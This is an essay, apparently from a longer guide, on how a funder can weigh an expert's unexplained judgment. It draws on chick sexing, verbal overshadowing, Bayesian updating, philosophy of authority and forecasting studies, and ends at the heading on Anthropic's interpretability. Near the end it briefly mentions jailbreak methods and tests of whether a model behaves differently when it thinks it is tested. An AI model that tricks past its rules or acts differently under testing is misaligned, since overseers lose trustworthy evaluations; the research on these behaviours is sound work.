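Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks before spending money to feed them, but the sexes look almost the same for the first month. Professional chick sexers can tell them apart within hours of hatching by glancing at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the bird's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, which is why philosophers like the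 example.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Comparing the circled areas, they found a bump that was usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that this was it. None of the professionals they interviewed remembered seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their work.

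Biederman and Shiffrar then showed the photographs to people who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them spent about a minute reading a page of instructions based on the sketch before trying again.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who didn't | 59% | 54% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | (tested once) |

The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the novices had picked up much of what the professionals were doing.

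The novices still hadn't become chick sexers. The photographs came from articles on rare and difficult types, and if we weight them by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rises to 84% and the novices' to 90%. The professionals were also used to live birds, whose bump they can squeeze to see its shape better. The page of instructions didn't cover how to open the vent without hurting the chick, which also takes skill. The professionals estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% and then several years to reach their best, with most of that time spent learning the rare types. Those last few points were worth the effort because some hatcheries demanded 99%, and one paid a cent for each correct bird but charged 35 cents for each mistake.

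Much of the skill that experts call inexpressible can be expressed if someone, usually an outsider, works at it. Carlson could point to the place but hadn't drawn the diagram, and the nurses could tell stories about babies but hadn't sorted the cues. We can't say how often this succeeds, since failed attempts are less likely to become famous. Chick sexing is also an easy case because there are only two possible answers and one feature settles most birds, whereas a research proposal can fail in many ways. Still, when a researcher says "I can't explain it," the grant-maker should take this to mean only that the researcher hasn't managed to explain it so far.

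### What describing a judgment can do to it

Asking for reasons can also make a judgment worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked half of them to spend five minutes describing the robber. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Some suspected it wasn't real, because later studies found smaller effects and suspiciously few failed to find one.

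Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, settled that question with the original video and lineup. Their first procedure mistakenly had people write a description of the robber right after the video and see the lineup 20 minutes later. Across 31 laboratories, writing the description lowered correct identifications by only four percentage points. A laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analyzed the results, and 22 of the laboratories repeated the study with the description just before the lineup. Describing the robber then lowered correct identifications by 16 points, and the effect was in the same direction in all 22 laboratories.

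It's less clear that describing the robber damaged anyone's memory. When people who had described him made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was always in the lineup, so anyone who became more cautious about choosing would have scored worse. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, accepts that the effect is smaller than he first reported and appeared in the replication only as failures to choose. He suggests that describing a face may put people into the habit of examining it feature by feature, which is a poor way to recognize someone. If so, the habit may wear off, which would fit the small effect after a 20-minute gap. But the two versions also differed in how long people waited before describing the robber, so we can't be sure which delay matters.

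Giving reasons seems to affect preferences too. In the first study in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted strawberry jams. Students who analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who only rated them. The usual explanation, given in JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, is that looking for reasons draws attention to features that are easy to notice but don't matter much. Someone who can describe a jam's chunkiness but not what makes it taste good may start to rate it on chunkiness. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that a person's attitude may shift toward whatever reason comes to mind.

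The students were not professional tasters, and training may give some protection. In a 1996 experiment by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, people tasted a red wine, described it, and then tried to recognize it among others. Describing the wine made recognition worse for regular wine drinkers with no training, but not for trained experts, presumably because the experts had words that fitted what they tasted. This is one experiment about wine. The researcher has spent years writing referee reports, so on most aspects of a proposal he is probably more like the trained taster. But he has said that he can't put this judgment into words, so here he may be no better protected than the students who tasted the jam.

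The grant-maker can avoid most of the risk by asking for the expert's probability first and writing it down. If he changes his mind while explaining his reasons, she should ask again the next day. If the two numbers differ, she should look for a new fact or argument that explains the difference. If there isn't one, the first number probably reflects his experience better.

### Tests that replace an explanation

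If asking the researcher produces no reasons, you can still investigate whether he can't explain his judgment, hasn't explained it yet, won't explain it, or has no good reason for it. You can do this without relying on his own account.

If he really can't give his reasons, he should still be able to sort cases, as a chick sexer does without explaining how. The grant-maker could test this by showing him 20 pairs of anonymous old proposals, each with one failure and one success, and asking him to pick the failures. Someone who was only guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. She should also have someone without his experience try the same pairs, in case the failures are obvious to everybody.

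She can test whether there is a stable reason behind his verdicts by asking for the same judgment twice. A month after he has rated 30 proposals, she could mix ten of them into a new batch under different titles. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, then under the usual statistical assumptions the correlation between his ratings and how the projects turn out can't be more than about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). If the two sets are unrelated, his ratings reflect little beyond his mood that day.

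An expert with a fixed prejudice would pass that test easily, but she can adapt it to detect one by replacing the jargon with plain English in half of the repeated proposals. If he becomes more hopeful about those and not about the others, she has learned that the jargon was affecting him, which he might have sincerely denied. Nisbett and Wilson found out what influenced their subjects in the same way, by changing one detail and seeing whether the judgment changed.

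A researcher who won't share his reasons can still predict an intermediate result. If he has heard in confidence that a project's team is falling apart, he can tell the person asking that it won't have its first results by June without revealing how he knows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked Eliezer Yudkowsky for predictions of this general kind. The result should be one that the person asking and other informed people wouldn't already expect, so predicting that a research project will run late doesn't count for much. If the researcher is sure about the final outcome but won't predict anything that happens before it, the person asking has no reason yet to think that he is withholding something useful.

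When the reasons exist but would take a week to explain to an outsider, the expert can try to persuade a near-peer, someone who knows enough to follow the steps and doesn't already agree. The grant-maker asks the peer for her own probability before and after she and the expert talk for an hour. If she has gone from 50% to 80% and can name the step that moved her, the expert has an argument that persuaded at least one competent listener. If she has moved but can't say why, she may just be deferring to him, and the grant-maker may have only heard the same hunch from two people. The peer shouldn't be his former student or someone who depends on his goodwill. This also works when his reasons are secret, if he is willing to tell the peer and she can report that they are relevant without revealing them.

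### What to ask the researcher

The grant-maker has a phone call and a deadline on Friday. These questions follow the order of the nurses' interviews. The probability comes first so that the other questions can't affect it.

1. "What chance do you give the project of failing, and how long did you spend on the proposal before you thought so?"
2. "Tell me about a project that gave you the same feeling and then failed. What happened, from the beginning?"
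3. "Tell me about one that gave you that feeling and worked."
4. "And one that you expected to work but didn't. What had you missed?"
5. "Now go through this proposal with me from the first page. Where did your estimate change, and what was it before that?"
6. "What did you expect to find there that was missing?"
7. "If the same plan had come from a team you admire, what would your number be? What if they had twice the money, or twice the time?"
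8. "If you're right, what will have gone wrong by the summer?"
9. "Is there anything you know but would rather not tell me? Would you tell someone we both trust?"
10. "Who would disagree with you about this and understand your reasons?"

She should be careful not to suggest answers. If she asks whether the budget was what worried him, he may find that it was.

Suppose he says that his estimate fell on page six, where the team allows two weeks for checking its data by hand. That reminded him of two earlier projects that each spent most of a year on that step. He can't think of a project that gave him this feeling and succeeded. She asks what his estimate would be if the team had already finished the checking, and he says 60%. She can now ask the applicants how much of the data they have checked.

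## Decide how far to move your own belief

The applicants reply that they have checked about a tenth of their data. The grant-maker can look up for herself how long such checking took other teams. But the researcher also told her that he thinks the lead applicant will leave within a year. He got that impression when he met the man at a conference, and he can't say what gave it to him. She can't check this impression, so she has to decide how much it should count.

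### An assertion as evidence

She should start with what she would have believed if he had said nothing. If one lead applicant in five leaves during the first year, her starting probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Next, as with the doctors' gut feelings, she needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely he is to say this about someone who will leave than about someone who will stay. If he would say it about 60% of the leavers and 20% of the stayers, the ratio is 3.

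New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. His hunch has more than doubled her estimate, but she should still think the man will probably stay.

A second expert who is just as good and formed the same impression on his own would triple the odds again. But if he is only repeating what the researcher told him, he would say it whether or not it was true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he adds nothing. Often she won't know which is the case. Suppose there is an even chance that he is repeating what he heard. If the man is leaving, the second expert would agree with the researcher 80% of the time (always when he is repeating, and 60% of the time when he isn't). If the man is staying, the second expert would agree 60% of the time, so the ratio is only 4/3.

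| What she has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The researcher | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The researcher and someone who repeats him | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The researcher and someone who may be repeating him | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The researcher and an independent expert | 9 to 4 | 69% |

It's therefore worth asking the second expert where he got the idea before counting him.

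If she has a track record, she can calculate the ratio instead of guessing. Ben, the badly calibrated adviser, gave a 90% chance of failure to 35 of the 40 projects that failed and 15 of the 60 that succeeded. Dividing 35/40 by 15/60 gives 3.5, so if she starts at 50%, his "90%" should take her to 78%. He gave a 60% chance of failure to 5 of the 40 failures and 45 of the 60 successes, which gives a ratio of 1/6. His "60%" should therefore lower her estimate from 50% to 14%, even though he is saying that the project is more likely to fail than not.

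The easiest mistake here is to count the same fact twice. If she has already raised her starting figure because the salary is low, and the low salary also gave the researcher his impression, then multiplying by 3 counts the salary twice. She needs to know how much his opinion adds to what she already knew, which is usually less than his overall record suggests.

### When a missing argument counts against the claim

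People often say that if an expert had a good reason, he would have given it. Whether that's right depends on how probable a written argument would be if the claim were true and the expert had tried to write one. Silence has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence:

Ratio for silence = P(no good argument | claim true) ÷ P(no good argument | claim false)

Here are some made-up values for an expert whose assertion has already brought her to 43%.

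| Situation | Chance of a good argument if the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio for silence | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He tried, and such claims usually have a reason that fits on a page | 80% | 10% | 0.22 | 14% |
| He tried, and the claim is about how a person came across | 15% | 5% | 0.89 | 40% |
| He hasn't tried | – | – | 1 | 43% |

In the first row, the missing argument counts against the claim more than his assertion counts for it. In the second, it hardly matters, because nobody could have written much whether the claim was true or false. The second column of chances is easy to forget, but a clever expert may be able to write a persuasive case for something false. The more easily he could do that, the less she can learn from whether he gives an argument.

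A recent example from mathematics is the exponent ω, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow with their size. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, no method can have an exponent below 2, and for decades nobody knew the true value of ω. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that ω was exactly 2. He doubted them because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none against it either. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4.

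This is one case, and he chose to tell it. But his reasoning was sound before anyone knew the answer. Very able people had worked on the question since the late 1960s, so they would probably have found a strong argument for 2, or for a larger number, if there were an easy one to find. That they had found neither was a reason not to be extremely sure of either answer, though it didn't favor one over the other.

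### What is left for authority once you have the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) covers the opposite case, in which the expert explains his reasoning. In its first example, a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and the listener sensibly believes the geologist. In the second, two people make surprising statements about physics. One gives a detailed argument with references, the other gives an argument full of leaps, and each says this is the best explanation he could give to anyone. Here the listener should go by the arguments, whoever the speakers are.

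Yudkowsky's reason is a causal chain. The truth of a claim makes good arguments for it available, and good arguments make experts believe it:

truth → argument → expert's belief

If the chain is right, then once you know how good the argument is, learning that an expert believes it tells you nothing more:

P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

A statistician would say that the argument "screens off" the authority. Yudkowsky adds that the screening is never quite complete in practice, because an expert is more likely than you are to know of a counterargument you haven't heard. The expert's agreement therefore still carries some weight after you have followed every step.

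The chain doesn't fit an unarticulated judgment. The nurse's belief that a baby is ill comes from cues in the baby, and any argument she gives afterward is a side branch:

truth → cues → expert's belief → stated argument

A weak argument at the end of this second chain is little evidence about the cues. So when no argument is available, nothing screens off the speaker's authority, and what you know about the speaker is nearly all the evidence you have, as with the geologist and the teenager. The essay is sometimes a reason to ignore experts, but only for someone who has the argument and can judge it.

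Most experts are somewhere in between, and the grant-maker can separate the reasons the researcher can state from the intuition he can't. He said 90%, but 60% assuming the team had finished checking its data. The unfinished checking therefore accounts for most of his pessimism, and she can test that argument herself. Once she has, she should give his confidence in it no further weight. She then only has to decide how far to defer to him on the difference between his 60% and her own 50%.

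### Why trust an expert at all, and which one

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe what you can't check.

1. The expert has good reasons for a claim, which come from an inquiry I haven't made.
2. I have good reasons to think that she has them.
3. So I have good reasons to believe the claim, even if I don't know what her reasons are and wouldn't understand them.

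Hardwig argued that you can have good reason to believe something without holding the evidence yourself. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work, and some couldn't have explained how their colleagues got a given number. If relying on other people's reasons couldn't justify belief, nobody would be justified in believing the result, including the people who published it.

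That seems right to me of physics, where other teams will try to knock the result down. — 

With a hunch, the second premise is the weak point. The grant-maker needs good reasons to think that the researcher's impression comes from real cues, and the researcher's confidence isn't a good reason to think so.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman took up the harder case of two experts who disagree and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use.

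| Evidence | How a novice can use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She may not follow them, but she can notice who answers the other's objections | A smooth debater can be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Count those who made up their own minds | Followers agree with whatever their leader thinks |
| Other people's appraisals of the experts | Degrees, prizes, the opinion of colleagues | The appraisers may share the experts' mistakes |
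| Interests and biases | Ask who gains if she believes him | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track records | Check past claims that anyone can now verify | There may be few of them |

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. In his example, a novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations for an eclipse, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether the sky goes dark. When an expert can't explain his judgment, the novice has no argument to assess, so the expert's track record matters even more.

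### Should the expert's belief replace your own reasons?

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski gives a bolder answer than Hardwig or Goldman. Suppose I conscientiously judge that I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief should then replace my own reasons about the question, rather than be weighed alongside them. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that I should weigh it with everything else, even if it usually counts the most.

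The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some set of questions. If I always follow him, I make as many mistakes as he does. If I sometimes go with my own view when we disagree, I replace his answers with ones that are wrong more often. So I do best by disregarding my own view.

Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a novice on 60%, yes and no are correct equally often, and their mistakes are unrelated.

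| | Share of questions | Chance that the expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 56% | 86% |
| They disagree | 44% | 73% |

When the novice and the expert disagree, the expert is still right 73% of the time. Overriding the expert in a random quarter of those cases would lower the novice's overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. So Raz's argument works for deciding which answer to give.

Deferring completely to the expert doesn't work for deciding how confident to be. A novice who always gives the expert's answer 80% is too sure when she and the expert disagree and not sure enough when they agree. If she says 73% when they disagree and 86% when they agree, her Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.156. The gain is tiny, and it would vanish if the expert had already taken account of everything she knows. But it means her own view is still evidence, even though it was too weak to change the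 verdict.

Arnon Keren and Lackey have each suggested how a novice could be right more often than the expert. Keren's novice suspends judgment in some of their disagreements, and Lackey's follows the expert unless she is certain that he is wrong. Either policy works only if she can tell which disagreements are his mistakes. If her feeling of certainty isn't a reliable sign, she will overrule him when he is right, like the expert who reversed 20 of a formula's predictions and lowered its score. But if she knows a decisive fact that he doesn't, such as the broken leg, she should overrule him.

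In practice the grant-maker also doesn't know whether the researcher is an authority. Suppose she is 60% sure that his judgment about this project is good enough to adopt his 90% estimate outright, and would otherwise stay at 50%. Then she should end up at 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. She should defer fully only if she has no doubts about him, which will almost never be the case.

### The objection from blind trust

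If an authority's belief replaces all my own reasons, I seem to have no way to notice that he has lost his mind. For example, a follower who has set aside her own view of whether the world will end on Tuesday can't use that view to doubt a prophet who says it will.

Adding his belief to the other evidence avoids this, because an absurd claim starts out very unlikely and also makes the speaker less credible. Suppose the grant-maker thinks there is a 90% chance that the researcher is skilled and a 10% chance that he is a blusterer. He then makes a wild claim, of a kind that a skilled researcher would make once in a thousand conversations and a blusterer once in twenty. The probability that he is skilled falls from 90% to about 15% (the odds go from 9:1 to 9:50), while her belief in the claim changes less.

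True claims can also sound wild, and novices are bad at telling them from false ones. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, defends giving expert testimony special weight, often enough to outweigh how implausible a claim seems. He is answering the philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield, who describe a cult leader who makes up an excuse after his predicted doomsday passes quietly, and whose followers should presumably discount him after that. Levy agrees that deference should be critical, but he rejects the rule that we should heavily discount anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. People who doubt climate change accuse climate scientists of doing that, because the scientists now speak of "climate change" and used to speak of "global warming". Levy argues that a novice who thinks she has caught the experts out has usually made a mistake herself,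 and that she should never conclude otherwise without help from someone with the expertise.

This is good advice about a whole science, where thousands of people have had the chance to object. It applies much less to a lone expert with a hunch, because nobody else has tested what he says. Some excuses can be tested, though. When the Glasgow physicists failed to match the Russian's figure, he told them the piece of sapphire they had used was poor. That sounded like an excuse, but it implied that a better crystal would do better, and one did. A prophet who moves the date has also made a new prediction, which his followers can at least check.

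### Combining several experts

Before the grant-maker combines two researchers' estimates, she has to ask what each of them saw. Suppose each gives the project an 80% chance of failing. If they are working from the same information, she should average their estimates, which gives 80%, because the second researcher has only confirmed how to read that information. If each has noticed something different, and each would have said 50% without it, she should multiply their odds. Each gives odds of 4 to 1 that the project will fail, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%.

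She also has to decide whether the experts deserve equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His method, now known as the classical model, doesn't require the experts to give their reasons.

1. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers some test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, and the experts don't.
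2. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. He should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst counts how often the truth landed in each of the four ranges. A calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers there. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as his if he really were calibrated.
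4. The analyst also scores how narrow his ranges are, because anyone can be calibrated by giving huge ones.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Below some cutoff for calibration, he gets no weight.

Take two experts who answer ten test questions each.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
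| Second expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The true value fell outside the second expert's ranges six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to double his information score, he gets about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 50% in a plain average.

The method favors people who accurately judge how much they know, regardless of their reputation or how badly they explain themselves. But it depends entirely on good test questions, which may not exist for a claim about which line of research will matter in 20 years.

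### People who defer to people who defer

Goldman's point about followers also applies when two people follow each other. Suppose two funders both start at 20%. The first hears the researcher's hunch and moves to 43%. She tells the second, who trusts her and also moves to 43%. A month later he mentions that he is worried about the project. She has forgotten that he got this from her, so she counts him as a second expert and moves to 69%. He hears about that and moves to 87%, and when she hears about his move, she reaches 95%. Their only evidence is still the researcher's impression from a conference, but both are now very confident, and each can honestly say that a well-informed colleague agrees.

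They can prevent it by each keeping two separate estimates, one that ignores other people's opinions and one that takes them into account. They should pass on only the first as their own judgment. The grant-maker can say, "I'd have said 20%. I'm at 43% because of one phone call." The other funder then knows there is one source and can call him.

How an expert came by a belief also matters. Suppose two researchers both give a 50% chance to a claim that most people in the field put at 33%. One began at 33% and moved after a year of experiments. The other has said 50% since he was a student. The first has learned something the grant-maker hasn't, so she should move toward his estimate. The second may only have started from a different place, and she can learn little from his number. Similarly, agreement within a group with unusual opinions is weak evidence if its members mostly joined because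 they already held those opinions.

### Two intuitions about P versus NP

In late 2026, two leading experts on the P versus NP problem reported opposite intuitions about it within about a week. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every question whose answers it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, who has written a popular book about it, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking such a list is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Nearly all experts believe that no fast way exists, meaning that P ≠ NP, but they can't prove it.

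On November 25, Aaronson wrote that he now felt "in [his] bones, for the first time ever," that a proof was not far off. On December 3, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he didn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported the same day that the problem was still open.

They agree about P ≠ NP. Aaronson's credence was 97% until October, when AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It then dropped to 95%, and in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put it at 96%. They also both knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the 1970s. They disagree about how to interpret this shared evidence, so an outsider can't settle the disagreement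 by asking who knows more facts.

Experts can put some of their intuition into words. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the algebraic circuits in the new proof could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so proving limits on them gives no technique for proving limits on everything a computer can do. Aaronson was struck by a different result, an AI's proof that ω is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Either a problem about as hard as P ≠ NP has now been solved, or his sense of difficulty was wrong, in which case his sense of how soon the next one will be solved may be unreliable too.

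Fortnow's other main reason is that a proof must rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because their infinite number can't be the whole obstacle. A reader of his blog pointed out that mathematicians have long had a simple proof that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Another fairly replied that it is harder to rule out only the fast algorithms. But the new results on ω and VP ≠ VNP also rule out infinite families of methods.

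Neither man could have had much practice at this forecast, because famous problems are rarely solved, and a lifetime of watching people fail to solve them is poor training for guessing what machines will do. The records we have support this. William Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, scored his own forecasts for another famous problem, the Unique Games Conjecture.

| When he made the forecast | When he expected a proof | What happened |
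|---|---|---|
| 2006 | By 2011 | No proof |
| 2016 | By 2026 | OpenAI proved it in 2026 |
| January 2026 | In 10 to 20 years | The proof took seven months |

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, counts the last one as a miss. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes more surprises, including a conjecture of Erdős and Turán about evenly spaced numbers. He had thought people might prove the next case, and AI proved every case. But a list of surprises leaves out the problems that stayed unsolved. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that in OpenAI's October release, the system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

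Fortnow's own record on AI is mixed. In June, Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, saw a "huge chasm" between the problems AI was then solving and the seven Clay Millennium problems, which include P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. By November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon and has "given up predicting" what it will prove next, except for P versus NP. Aaronson did better on the one occasion that is easy to check, though he gave a good warning rather than a forecast. The night before he heard about the Riemann proof, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a dinner companion asked whether such a proof was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

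An outsider deciding how far to move her belief first needs a claim with a date, such as a correct proof of P ≠ NP by the end of 2030. Suppose she has read about the autumn's results and gives this a 20% chance. Aaronson's feeling is some evidence because he has followed the problem for decades and never had it before. But it came in the middle of an astonishing week, and he might well have had it even if the proof were 50 years away. Her 20% also already reflects the results that prompted it, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous. Fortnow's assertion should move her less than his standing suggests, because he said the same thing in June, before any of this happened, and says his view hasn't wavered. He may be right not to waver. But if he would say it whether or not a proof was close, she learns little from hearing it again, and a ratio of 0.8 is about right.

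1/4 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, or a probability of about 29%

Both ratios are guesses. Ratios of 3 and 0.5 would give her 27%, and ratios of 1.5 and 0.9 would give her 25%, so over this range the guesses matter less than her starting figure. The two intuitions together shouldn't change her estimate much.

She could learn more from a smaller prediction. Aaronson gave no date, and when he asked himself the day before whether the proof would come tomorrow or in a year, he answered, "Who the hell knows?" Fortnow's prediction is easier to test. In June he told would-be provers to begin with easier problems, such as showing that no algorithm solves the standard logic problem SAT in quadratic time (time that grows only with the square of the problem's size). He called these problems vastly simpler than P ≠ NP and predicted that nobody would solve them either. If an AI solves one next spring, anyone who has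 been relying on Fortnow's intuition should move a long way toward Aaronson's.

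## Sort alignment researchers' judgments by the feedback behind them

When the senior researcher says the project will fail, he could mean any of three things. He may expect the main experiment to find nothing. He may think the line of research is a dead end even if the experiment succeeds. Or he may think advanced AI is so likely to end in disaster that this kind of work can't make a difference. The grant-maker should ask which he means, because the researcher has had very different opportunities to learn to make each of these judgments.

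| Judgment | Outcomes he can have seen | How soon he sees them |
|---|---|---|
| How a planned experiment will turn out | Dozens a year | Days to months |
| Which research direction will pay off | A few in a career | Five years or more, and people may still argue about the result |
| How likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe | None | Perhaps never |

A researcher who runs one experiment a week sees roughly 50 results a year. If it takes about five years to learn whether a research direction works, the same researcher will see only about four of their own directions play out in 20 years, plus whatever they learn from other people's. Their expertise may well be fractionated, with more reliable intuitions about experiments than about research directions.

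### How an experiment will turn out

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested AI researchers on a task close to predicting whether an experiment will work, and they did no better than chance. Researchers ought to be good at such predictions, because the results come quickly and are usually clear, and researchers see their own failures.

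For each question, researchers read about two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules, and judged which had scored better on a set of standard tests. The correct answers came from published papers. The 25 researchers all worked on language models or related systems. They had written an average of 19 papers each, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging. Each of the 45 pairs went to five researchers, who spent about nine minutes on it.

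| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 (49%) |
| The best expert on each topic | 27 (60%) |
| A language model trained for the task, with a tool for finding papers | 29 (64%) |

The 60% doesn't show that any of the experts had skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. If five people each flip a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts voted with the majority 75% of the time, but five coin-flippers would do so 69% of the time, so their agreement is only weak evidence of a shared understanding of the field.

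Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and the majority vote's true accuracy could be as high as 63%. The experts were also reading short summaries of strangers' methods, whereas a researcher predicting his own experiment knows the code, the data and the recent results. So these results cast more doubt on a quick opinion about someone else's proposal, like the one the grant-maker got over the phone, than on a researcher's forecasts about his own lab's work.

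The experts failed to predict outcomes that were at least partly predictable. GPT-4.1 also did no better than chance until Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs of methods with known winners. It then picked the winner in 77% of the 1,585 pairs in a larger test, each with at least one method published after the model's original training data ended. Human researchers rarely get to practice predicting winners and then checking the answers. They usually read about a new method in a paper that already reports its success, so they don't have to predict the result first.

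The 77% may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The model got 64% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also can't rule out that it relies on superficial features of the descriptions, although it passed most of their tests for this. The human experts relied on at least one such feature, since they often favored the method with more mathematics even when the simpler one had won.

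When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, since it was written by a model that performed near chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had more success with a much smaller model on a similar task. Their model got 77.1% right when it gave only an answer and 71.4% when it also gave reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5, without special training, got 61.1%. In both studies, the most accurate predictor gave no explanation, so the only reason to trust it was its score on new cases.

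Alignment was one of the five topics, but it supplied at most 12 of the 45 pairs, too few to score separately. The results should apply reasonably well to alignment experiments of the same form, such as comparing two training methods to see which makes a model refuse more harmful requests. But many alignment experiments test whether something happens at all, for example whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test. How well someone picks winners on a benchmark is little guide to how well they would predict those results.

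An alignment researcher can find out how good his judgment is with almost no effort. If he writes down a probability before each weekly experiment, he'll have a useful record of 30 scored forecasts in seven months.

### Which research direction will pay off

A project is slightly larger than an experiment. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with project ideas that expert reviewers had already scored from 1 to 10, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by a language model. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where the ideas had come from.

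| | Average score as an idea | Average score once carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The reviewers had been much too hopeful about the AI's ideas. They seem to have judged the human ideas well, but only on average, as Ana did with her projects. Si and colleagues found that individual ideas' scores before and after being carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, the ones that had excited reviewers most even tended to be less exciting once carried out.

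Some of that weakness is noise. Each score averaged a few reviewers who often disagree, which would lower the correlation even if they had real insight, and 43 projects is a small sample. But the reviewers' comments suggest another cause: before there were any results, they often assumed that the method would work and considered how interesting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen measurements and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had mentioned at the idea stage. A grant-maker who collects referees' scores should therefore check whether referees score a project highly because they expect it to work or because it would be great if it did.

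Six of the 43 projects were about AI safety. But all 43 tried new ways of wording instructions to a language model, a kind of idea Si and colleagues chose because one person could test it within three months. A research direction may need dozens of people for years, and we have no comparable experiment that assigned research directions at random. We have only individual cases, and one of the biggest has recently produced some evidence.

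### Anthropic's bet on interpretability

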